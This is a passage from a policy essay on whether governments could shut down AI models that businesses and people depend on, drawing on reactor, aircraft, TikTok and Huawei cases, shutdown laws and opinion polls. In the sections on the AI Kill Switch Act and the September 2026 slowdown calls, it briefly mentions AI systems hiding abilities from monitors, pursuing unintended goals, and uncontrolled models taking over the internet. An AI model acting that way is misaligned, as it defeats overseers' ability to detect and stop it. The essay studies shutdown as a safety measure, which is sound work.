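People had already seen serious harm in every case. Germany and New Zealand acted before such harm happened at home, but both could point to deaths or destruction elsewhere. No government in the five cases accepted large losses because experts predicted a kind of disaster that had never happened. Officials who wanted to shut down a widely used AI system before its first major accident would have to accept large losses based on such a prediction.

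Agreement about the cause seems to affect the speed of a shutdown more than whether it happens. The FAA stopped all flights within an hour of the second plane hitting the World Trade Center, but it grounded the 737 MAX more than four months after the first crash, and only after a second. Germans never agreed on how dangerous their reactors were, but a long-established anti-nuclear movement and a government that had changed its position were enough to close them.

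People seem to accept a shutdown for longer when they have a good substitute for what was shut down. Japan and Germany could do without their reactors for years because other power plants produced most of the missing electricity. Nothing could replace air travel across the whole United States, and the grounding of flights there lasted two days. Lockdowns lasted longer even though people had poor substitutes for what they gave up, but governments spent enormous sums on wages, benefits and loans to make them bearable. If AI follows this pattern, governments might withdraw one model for months, as aviation authorities did with the 737 MAX, but a shutdown of all frontier models would probably have to be short or accompanied by heavy public spending.

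Whether a society accepts a shutdown also depends on who bears the burden. Boeing was responsible for the MAX and bore much of the cost of grounding it. In Germany, most of the burden fell on people who did not know they were bearing it. An AI shutdown would be harder to accept in this respect, because the burden would be obvious to the customers who bore it.

Four of the five shutdowns were meant to be temporary, and the fifth started as a three-month pause. The intention to restart probably made them easier to order, but it was a poor guide to how long they would last. Most Japanese reactors, for example, are still off. A company whose AI model is shut down for an investigation that is expected to be short might therefore be wise to start looking for a replacement.

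Aviation authorities had clear legal power and used it regularly. In Germany, courts later ruled that the original order to stop the reactors at the Biblis plant was unlawful, yet the reactors never restarted. Legal uncertainty did not prevent the shutdown, but it exposed taxpayers to compensation claims.

### Choosing cases where the shutdown happened

These cases all ended in a shutdown, so they cannot show how often societies refuse one. This is a serious problem for estimating the odds of a shutdown, but it matters less for testing the strong claim, which rules out such cases entirely. A defender of that claim could reply that AI will be harder to replace than reactors or aircraft, but then the obstacle would be the difficulty of replacing AI rather than dependence in general.

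Testing the weak claim requires a comparison that includes countries that did not act. The Fukushima accident allows one, because about 30 countries had nuclear power in 2011 and all of them learned about it. Only Japan stopped all its reactors, and Germany was the only other country that immediately closed a large share of them. France, which got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power, kept its reactors running, as the weak claim predicts. But the United States also kept its reactors running, although it got only about a fifth of its electricity from them, slightly less than Germany did. Dependence therefore explains at most some of the difference. Public opinion, earthquake risk and the price of other fuels also varied.

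Germany closed eight reactors in 2011 but refused to ban Russian gas in 2022. A gas ban was expected to cause a larger and more sudden loss, while the early reactor closures barely changed wholesale prices.

Critics can also object that some of these shutdowns were mistakes. If so, they are even stronger evidence against the strong claim, since governments accepted heavy costs without enough danger to justify them. But they are poor models, because they suggest that a society can shut down the wrong thing or keep the wrong thing running, depending on whether the danger or the cost of a shutdown is easier to see.

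A shutdown that people regret may also make the next one less likely. Japan has dropped its goal of relying less on nuclear power, and Deschenes notes that South Korea paused its phase-out because of concerns about energy security. If a government withdrew an AI model at great expense and investigators later found it harmless, officials might demand much stronger evidence before withdrawing another.

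## Technologies kept in use because people depended on them

The reactors, aircraft and businesses in those cases stopped, at least for a while, but two Chinese technologies stayed in use in the United States after Congress voted to remove them. One is the short-video app TikTok, whose owner had until January 2025 to sell its American business or lose access to US app stores. The other is network equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, which some small telecoms companies were still replacing in October 2026, more than six years after Congress passed a law to remove it.

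Lawmakers had similar fears about TikTok and about network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Chinese law can require companies to cooperate with the intelligence services, so TikTok might hand over Americans' data or change what they see, and the equipment might be used for spying. *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List* (Neenan, 2026) notes that Huawei and ZTE deny this. Because the fears were similar, comparing the two cases helps show what else affected the outcome.

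### TikTok

Donald Trump tried to force a sale of TikTok in 2020, but a court blocked his order. In 2024 Congress passed a bipartisan law that barred app stores from offering TikTok downloads or updates after 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance, its Chinese parent company, gave up control of the American business. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously, according to CBS News' *TikTok finalizes deal to form new U.S. entity to avoid ban*.

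TikTok briefly went offline as the deadline for its US ban approached. Users protested and lobbied lawmakers, and congressional support for the ban weakened, according to The Tech Portal's *Oracle-led group to take control of TikTok US operations* (2026). President Biden left enforcement to Trump, who had joined TikTok in 2024 to court young voters and had promised to save it. Every few months, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to penalise companies that carried the app. Meanwhile, its monthly US users rose from about 170 million in 2024 to 200 million, as Jacobs reports in *TikTok's long-running US saga ends with a deal that averts a ban*.

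The TikTok sale closed on 22 January 2026, 368 days after the law's deadline. The software company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX together own 45% of the new American company, and ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the legal limit of 20%. The new company leases ByteDance's recommendation algorithm and will retrain it on American data. ByteDance still manages TikTok's advertising, marketing and e-commerce, according to *The deal to secure TikTok's future in the US has finally closed* (Duffy, 2026).

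This is probably not the separation Congress had in mind. The law forbids any operational relationship between the new owners and ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm, but it lets the president decide whether a sale qualifies. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said his committee would hold a hearing on whether the party could still influence the algorithm.

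### Why the ban was not enforced

TikTok's roughly 170 million American users did not stop Congress from voting for a ban. The size of the user base seems to have mattered more once the ban was about to take effect and users could see what they would lose. Lawmakers may find it easier to vote for a shutdown well in advance than to defend it when it is about to start.

Most of the dependence on TikTok was not economic. Some people earned their living on it, but viewers could switch to Instagram Reels or YouTube Shorts, and some moved to RedNote, another Chinese app. Businesses and public services could have carried on without it. If ease of replacement were all that mattered, TikTok would probably have been easy to shut down. The case fits better with Oliver Sourbut's suggestion that emotional attachment might create as much pressure as economic reliance. A chatbot that millions of people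 enjoy talking to could therefore be harder to withdraw than a model that handles a bank's paperwork, even if losing the bank's model would cost more.

There were other reasons for the delay:

- **Electoral politics:** Trump had threatened to ban TikTok himself in 2020 and changed his position after using it to reach voters. His reversal depended on TikTok's popularity, but a president with different supporters might have enforced the law.
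- **Foreign policy:** a sale needed China's approval, and The Tech Portal notes that Chinese export controls on algorithms had hindered an earlier attempt. Trump thanked President Xi Jinping for approving the deal and said Xi "could have gone the other way". Negotiations might have taken months even if TikTok had had few users.
- **Doubt about the harm:** Masnick, Bode and colleagues, in *tiktok ban*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, call the fears a moral panic. They point out that people kept using the same app after the sale, and that in July 2026 government lawyers said officials could use it on work devices again. A change of owner could make an app safer without changing how it looks, so this does not settle the question, but lawmakers who doubted the danger had less reason to insist on a ban.

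These pressures all favoured delay and came at about the same time, so nobody can say how much of it the users caused.

The design of the law also made the TikTok ban easier to avoid. TikTok could keep running as long as the Justice Department punished nobody, whereas Japan's stopped reactors stayed off if officials did nothing. The ban had clear legal authority, but that was not enough when the president did not want to enforce it. A ban on an AI model that relied on fining cloud companies could fail in the same way.

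The sale gave Trump an alternative to closing TikTok or ignoring the law. A government that distrusted an AI developer could likewise force it to sell its models to another company, and customers might hardly notice. This would help if the danger came from the owner, but not if the model itself were dangerous.

### Huawei and ZTE equipment

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, barred carriers in November 2019 from spending its subsidies on Huawei or ZTE equipment. A law signed in March 2020 set up a programme, usually called "rip and replace", to pay smaller carriers to remove the equipment they already had. The carriers that received subsidies estimated that replacing it would cost $1.837 billion, according to the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2021). Congress provided $1.9 billion.

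By July 2022 the FCC had approved applications worth $4.98 billion, 2.7 times the first estimate. Little of the increase came from Congress's decision to open the programme to carriers with up to 10 million customers, instead of two million. The budget covered only 39.5% of the costs of carriers with two million customers or fewer, which implies that those carriers alone needed roughly $4.8 billion. The first estimate left out carriers that received no subsidies, and the carriers it included may have underestimated the work.

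Carriers could not switch off the old equipment until they had a replacement. The FCC (2024) warned Congress in a letter that some carriers might have to shut down their networks for lack of money, and that these carriers might be the only mobile broadband providers in some rural areas. Nearly 40% of participants said they could not finish replacing the equipment without more funding.

That December Donovan, the head of a trade association for smaller carriers, went further. He said in *Statement by CCA President & CEO Tim Donovan* that some members had already closed parts of their networks, which cut people off from the 911 emergency number. Lennighan (2024), in *Industry wades in as Rosenworcel again asks for Rip and Replace cash*, reported the claim as part of a campaign for more money, so the association had a reason to emphasise the worst cases. But the lack of money was clearly an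 obstacle, since 52 of the 64 extensions the FCC had granted by May 2024 were at least partly due to it.

In December 2024, Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion. Most carriers then had until 8 May 2026 to finish. By mid-June they had certified only 53 of 126 projects as complete, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). The share of carriers reporting trouble obtaining equipment had risen from about 17% to 35% in six months.

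According to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026), half of the 26 companies that received extra time in May blamed shortages of equipment or services, and seven were waiting for permits. One company had to relocate a migratory bird's nest, and another, in Alaska, had to bring materials by barge and then helicopter. The FCC said it expected no further extensions to be necessary.

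The FCC granted four more extensions in September. According to its *Streamlined Resolution of Requests* (2026), a carrier called NfinityLink received an extension until March 2027, partly because its new supplier needed up to 12 months to deliver. Companies building data centres had made the equipment scarce. Another carrier, in Wisconsin, needed crews certified by the owner of its towers, and the crew it had booked withdrew. *FCC OKs 14 More 'Rip And Replace' Extensions* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported another 14 extensions in October. Level 3, a larger carrier that received its first payment only in May 2026, has until May 2027.

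The number of finished projects overstates the remaining danger. Copper Valley Wireless in Alaska, for example, had removed and disposed of all its banned equipment by September, but its project was incomplete because part of the new network was not ready.

### Dependence and money

Because people depended on the Huawei and ZTE equipment, carriers kept it on while they waited for replacements. That dependence does not explain why they waited so long. The full cost of $4.98 billion is about 6% of one day's US output, so the country could easily afford it. Yet Congress did not cover the shortfall until more than two years after the FCC approved the carriers' applications. An auction of radio frequencies then raised enough to repay the Treasury loan by September 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026).

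Unlike TikTok's users, the carriers lobbied for money to remove the equipment, not for permission to keep it, and foreign policy favoured removal too. A rural carrier has little reason to care who made its antennas as long as they work and somebody else pays for them, whereas TikTok's users wanted that particular app. Most companies that use AI to sort invoices are probably more like the carriers, so compensation would remove much of their objection to a shutdown. It would do less to persuade people who are attached to a particular model, such as the Pentagon staff who were slow to give up Claude.

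Even with enough money, replacing everything at once creates shortages. Carriers with the same deadline needed the same antennas and few crews. Customers leaving an AI developer would similarly compete for its rivals' spare servers. A government could reduce the shortage by moving customers in stages, but some would then use the dangerous model for longer.

### Comparing refusals with accepted shutdowns

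The next table applies the six points from the accepted shutdowns to TikTok and the network equipment.

| | The five accepted shutdowns | TikTok | Huawei and ZTE equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Deaths or destruction in every case | Feared spying and manipulation | Feared spying |
| Agreement on its cause | Ranged from immediate to disputed | Disputed | Enough for Congress to fund removal, though the companies deny the danger |
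| Working fallback | Good for reactors and the 737 MAX, poor for US flights | Other video apps | Other manufacturers' equipment, after a long wait |
| Who paid | Varied | A ban would have hurt ByteDance, users and people who earn money on the app | Mostly the government, but carriers had to wait for the money |
| Meant to be temporary? | Yes, at least at first | No | No |
| Who had the power to order it | Usually clear, except in Japan | Congress, but the president controlled enforcement | Congress and the FCC |

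Visible harm and an intention to restart best distinguish the accepted shutdowns from the other cases. All five accepted shutdowns had both, while TikTok and the network equipment had neither. A government can start by pausing an AI system, though it cannot choose whether the system has already caused visible harm.

The quality of the substitutes is a weaker guide to which technologies stayed in use. TikTok stayed on despite having good substitutes, and American air travel stopped even though its substitutes were poor. The legal power to shut a technology down does not reliably predict the outcome either, since Japan's reactors stayed off without a general order and TikTok stayed on despite a law against it.

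With only seven cases, these patterns could easily be coincidences. Suppose a characteristic has nothing to do with the outcome, but five of the seven cases happen to have it. There are 21 ways to pick five cases out of seven, so the chance that it matches exactly the five accepted shutdowns is one in 21, or about 5%. With six independent characteristics like this, the chance that at least one matches is about 25%. Two matches would be less likely, but visible harm and the intention to restart are probably related, because a sudden disaster often leads to an emergency stop.

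The result also depends on how one classifies the cases. Carriers are replacing the Huawei and ZTE equipment, so one could count this case as an accepted shutdown that is running late. It would then be a permanent removal without visible harm, and neither pattern would hold. The Pentagon's removal of Claude does not fit the patterns either, since it was also meant to be permanent and did not follow a disaster.

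Most countries with nuclear power kept their reactors running after Fukushima, so visible harm is not enough by itself to get a technology shut down. The TikTok and network equipment cases both involve the United States and China in overlapping years, with the same kind of suspicion. They may reflect relations between those two countries more than how governments generally treat useful but dangerous technologies.

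## Laws, exit plans and public opinion

The president chose not to enforce the law against TikTok even though it was clear, and the law on shutting down AI is less clear. Few statutes mention switching off a model, and fewer address the people who would depend on it. Legislators in California and Montana tried to cover both issues.

### California and Montana

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have barred developers from starting to train a very large model until they could "promptly enact a full shutdown". According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a developer shutting down a model would also have had to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The bill did not specify how much disruption would justify leaving a dangerous model on. But each developer would have had to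 publish a plan, with some redactions, describing the conditions under which it would order a full shutdown. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would also have had to be able to cut off a customer's models.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because he objected to it singling out the largest models regardless of how people used them, not because of economic dependence on AI. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to maintain a way of shutting their models down.

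Montana came closer to addressing dependence directly. The marked-up text of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) contains three duties for anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure. Operators had to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time, and they had to consider the disruption this might cause. They also had to maintain and test a plan for running the facility without AI, which would have forced them to keep a working fallback.

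Legislators deleted all three. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* confirms that an amendment removed the shutdown requirement. The section now in force, *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025), requires only a "reasonable" risk management policy, which the operator writes after deploying the system. The amended bill also exempts anti-fraud software and chatbots with an acceptable use policy, so it would cover neither of the bank's AI programs.

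The act could even make a state-ordered shutdown harder, because any state restriction on the lawful private use of computing must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure as an example of such an interest, but the amendment removed that example. A court could still allow a shutdown because the list of examples is open-ended. The act also does not override federal law. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill for other states, keeps the limits on government but drops the operator's duty to write a risk policy.

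### Powers to withdraw a model

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could use an export control order to take an AI model away from everyone within hours. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Export controls are a crude tool for this because the order also cut off America's allies, as Lawfare points out.

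Another federal measure, voluntary government testing, could reveal problems before anyone depends on a model. An executive order of 2 June asked developers to let the government test their models' cyber abilities up to 30 days before wider release, according to an article from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would create an explicit emergency power. The government could act if a system unintentionally killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage, or if a system hid its abilities from monitors or pursued a goal its developer never intended. Officials would therefore not always have to wait for visible harm, which preceded all five of the accepted shutdowns described earlier.

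A developer would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the government would have five days to respond. The order would stay in force during this first review, so customers could be without the model for a week before it ended.

Anadolu Agency notes that Homeland Security would have no direct access to developers' servers, so the developer would have to carry out the order itself. The fine for disobeying could reach $20 million a day. That is severe for a company earning $500 million a year from a model, or about $1.4 million a day. But a company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from one would lose less by paying the fine than by giving up the revenue. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, which such a company might find harder to ignore.

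Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts the bill would help. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law to stop a cyber intrusion immediately. He also thinks companies would do only the legal minimum. He may well be right about an attack that ends within hours. An order would be more useful against a persistent fault, such as a model that keeps hiding what it does.

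The bill has gaps too. Lieu's office said it would not affect open-weight models as written. Frazier (2026) warns in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who should be able to order a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified.

The European Union already has a more explicit power. Under the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model when this is "necessary and appropriate" (European Commission's *Article 93*). It can first hold a formal dialogue with the developer and accept binding commitments instead of making the request. The power has applied since August 2026, and a developer that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

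A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives developers the procedural rights in EU product safety law. These normally include at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, except in an emergency. Customers who heard about the case could use those days to prepare. By comparison, Anthropic had less than five hours in June. Article 93 does not mention customers' reliance on a model, but EU measures must be proportionate, so a developer could object that a measure would disrupt its customers.

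National authorities in the EU can also withdraw high-risk AI systems, even for persistent paperwork failures such as a missing declaration of conformity, according to the European Commission's *Article 83*. Most duties on those systems do not apply yet.

China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, let regulators order a company to suspend a service it offers to the public if the company refuses to correct violations or the violations are serious. Regulators can also have foreign services blocked.

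None of these powers guarantees a complete shutdown. According to A-Team Insight, a financial technology publication, emergency powers to shut down British data centres could stop a system running in one place, but a service spread across several cloud regions might continue elsewhere.

### Exit plans and manual drills

Financial regulators have paid more attention to what happens to the customer. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have an exit strategy for any computer service that supports a critical or important function. The firm must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business or harming its clients. It must identify alternatives, plan how to move its data, and test the plan sufficiently. Its contract must oblige the supplier to keep providing the service during a transition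 period.

An emergency shutdown would make that last protection useless, since the supplier could not legally or safely keep the model running. The bank would then need a plan that works after the old model is gone. British guidance calls this a stressed exit, and banks are expected to plan for it separately. Ordinary contracts offer little help. Mondaq quotes an AI supplier's terms ruling out liability for any customer losses caused by a suspension.

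The EU act also allows supervisors, as a last resort, to make financial firms stop using a critical supplier's service. They must first consider whether stopping would endanger the firms' operations. Supervisors therefore have to weigh a firm's dependence on the supplier, and they have less reason to hesitate if the firm has a tested exit plan.

Britain also regulates the suppliers. Since January 2025 the Treasury has been able to designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the financial system. A designated supplier must test how it would cope with severe disruption and plan how customers would recover their data and move elsewhere if a service ended. Making a supplier more reliable could tempt banks to rely on it more, so the rules forbid suppliers from presenting their designation as an official endorsement.

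Little evidence so far shows that these exit plans would work in a shutdown. British supervisors found that only a minority of firms had tested theirs, and a bank that waited out the Microsoft outage did not learn whether it could move to a rival. The rules also cover only finance, so a logistics company that depends just as much on the same model does not have to make an exit plan.

Hospitals and airlines have more practice at working without their computers. American hospitals that treat Medicare patients must normally run two emergency exercises a year, and health privacy rules require them to plan for working without their electronic records. In 2018 Larsen and colleagues examined 76 reports of patient safety incidents during failures of such records. In 46% of them, the hospital had no backup procedure or staff had not followed it. In 28%, staff had carried out the procedure successfully.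 These figures show that writing a procedure is not enough, but they do not show how often backup procedures fail, because an outage that harmed nobody may not have been reported.

Airline pilots in the United States must regularly fly by hand in a simulator. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in 2014 and found that their control of the aircraft held up well even when they rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of where they were and deciding what to do next. A bank's drills could also miss the skills that fade if they only checked whether staff could still answer the phone. Someone who has spent two years approving an AI's decisions on disputed payments may need practice in making those decisions themselves.

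The earlier CrowdStrike calculation gives a rough idea of what such rules would be worth. By that estimate, withdrawing one model would cost the Fortune 500 $1.3 billion, or $300 million if a second model took over after a week. Preparation that made the switch possible would therefore save $1 billion per shutdown. If the chance of a shutdown or a similar outage were 5% a year, the preparation would be worth up to $50 million a year, or $100,000 per company. That might pay for a standby contract and regular tests, but not for call centre staff kept in reserve.

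### Who would gain and who would lose

The argument from dependence assumes that the people who would lose from a shutdown are organised and those who would benefit are not. Whether this is true depends on how many models are shut down, as the rough assessment below shows.

| Group | One developer's models stop | All frontier models stop |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Loses sales, perhaps permanently | Loses sales, but so do its rivals |
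| Other developers | Gain customers if they have enough servers | Lose sales |
| Investors | Lose little if they own shares in several developers | Lose heavily, as do owners of data centres |
| Business customers | Pay to switch models | Pay for staff, or get by with weaker models |
| Workers who use AI | Adjust to another model | Work more slowly |
| Workers whom AI may replace | Gain little, because employers switch models | May keep or regain their jobs if the shutdown lasts |
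| Rival states | Gain if their developers win the customers | Gain if their own models keep running |

The whole industry would oppose a shutdown of every frontier model. An order against one developer is easier to pass but also easier to misuse, since a company could exaggerate the danger of a competitor's product.

Some identifiable groups of workers would benefit from a shutdown, which complicates the argument. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said he could imagine self-driving trucks on the motorway around the clock. Drivers who fear for their jobs could support a long shutdown as firmly as their employers opposed it. A short one would do little for them, because few companies would hire drivers to cover a month's pause.

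Some politicians already see a potential alliance. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reported that the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, both headlined a September event calling for a stronger response to AI.

China would gain if the United States alone switched off its models. America's allies would lose access without a say, as they did in June, so they have a reason to build or buy models that Washington cannot withdraw. If they do, a future American shutdown order would harm them less but would also remove less of the danger.

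### Calls to slow down in September 2026

On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging companies to slow frontier AI development. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with the call. Altman also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of safety concerns, according to Kommersant's *Politico*. Public shareholders could have added to the pressure to keep OpenAI's products running.

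These were proposals to build new models more slowly. None of the three offered to withdraw a model that customers were using. A joint slowdown would let every company keep its present sales, so it would be a much smaller sacrifice than a shutdown. But Kommersant noted that an agreement between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could look like collusion under American antitrust law.

Kommersant also cited Amodei's fear that within six to 12 months a swarm of uncontrolled models could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the damage were $300 billion, a fully effective shutdown would be worthwhile at a cost of $1.3 billion once the disaster was 0.4% likely, and at $23 billion once it was 8% likely. Someone who takes his forecast seriously should therefore be willing to consider withdrawing existing models as well.

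Trump rejected a slowdown because he wants the United States to stay ahead of China, not because businesses depend on AI. He said on 26 September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". His administration had withdrawn Fable 5 three months earlier, so a president can evidently oppose slowing the whole industry and still switch off one company's model.

### What the polls asked

In the Associated Press-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times published in October, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten thought it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and a similar share said the same of protecting workers. Most also gave high importance to economic growth. Respondents could rate all of these goals as important, so the answers do not show which they would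 give up if a shutdown forced them to choose.

In a poll commissioned by Politico, the research firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults between 13 and 15 September to choose between pausing and continuing the development of more advanced AI. Pausing was favoured by 48% and continuing by 31%. Blaze Media paraphrased the options as pausing "to mitigate risks" and continuing "unabated". Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* described them as pausing because AI was already advanced enough, or continuing because more powerful models would greatly benefit humanity. Someone could choose a pause under the first wording and continued development under the second, so neither paraphrase should be treated as the actual question.

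Support for a pause was similar in the other five countries polled (Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain), ranging from 45% to 51% across all six. Among Americans who had voted for Trump, 44% wanted a pause and 40% wanted to continue. But on a separate question, nearly half of Trump's voters said the United States should not fall behind other countries even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

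Poll results depend heavily on how the question describes the trade-off. In December 2025, a Fox News poll asked registered voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful option, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. The question used the appealing word "careful" and did not describe what voters would have to give up for that option.

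None of these questions was about switching off AI that people already use. A development pause is more like OpenAI's pause in September, when customers apparently lost nothing. Many respondents would also lose nothing personally, at least immediately, from a pause. In the Fox News poll, 52% said they used AI rarely or never, though some of them probably use it without realising, for example when a bank's software answers their questions.

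Public support for a ban can fall as the ban becomes more likely. In polls by the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans in favour of banning TikTok fell from 50% in March 2023 to 32% in the summer of 2024, after Congress had passed its law but before anyone had lost access to the app.

A better poll question would name the system, the length of the shutdown and the price. If American households split the costs estimated earlier equally, each would pay about $10 for the withdrawal of one model ($1.3 billion in total), about $180 for a $23 billion shutdown, and about $2,500 under the highest estimate of $324 billion. Pollsters could quote each price to a different group and see where support falls below half. They could also describe the losses in other ways, such as a month of slower hospital appointments.

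Those answers would still only be predictions, and the programmers in METR's study misjudged how much AI helped them even after using it. A poll taken a week into a real shutdown would be better evidence of what people would tolerate, because respondents would have experienced being without AI.
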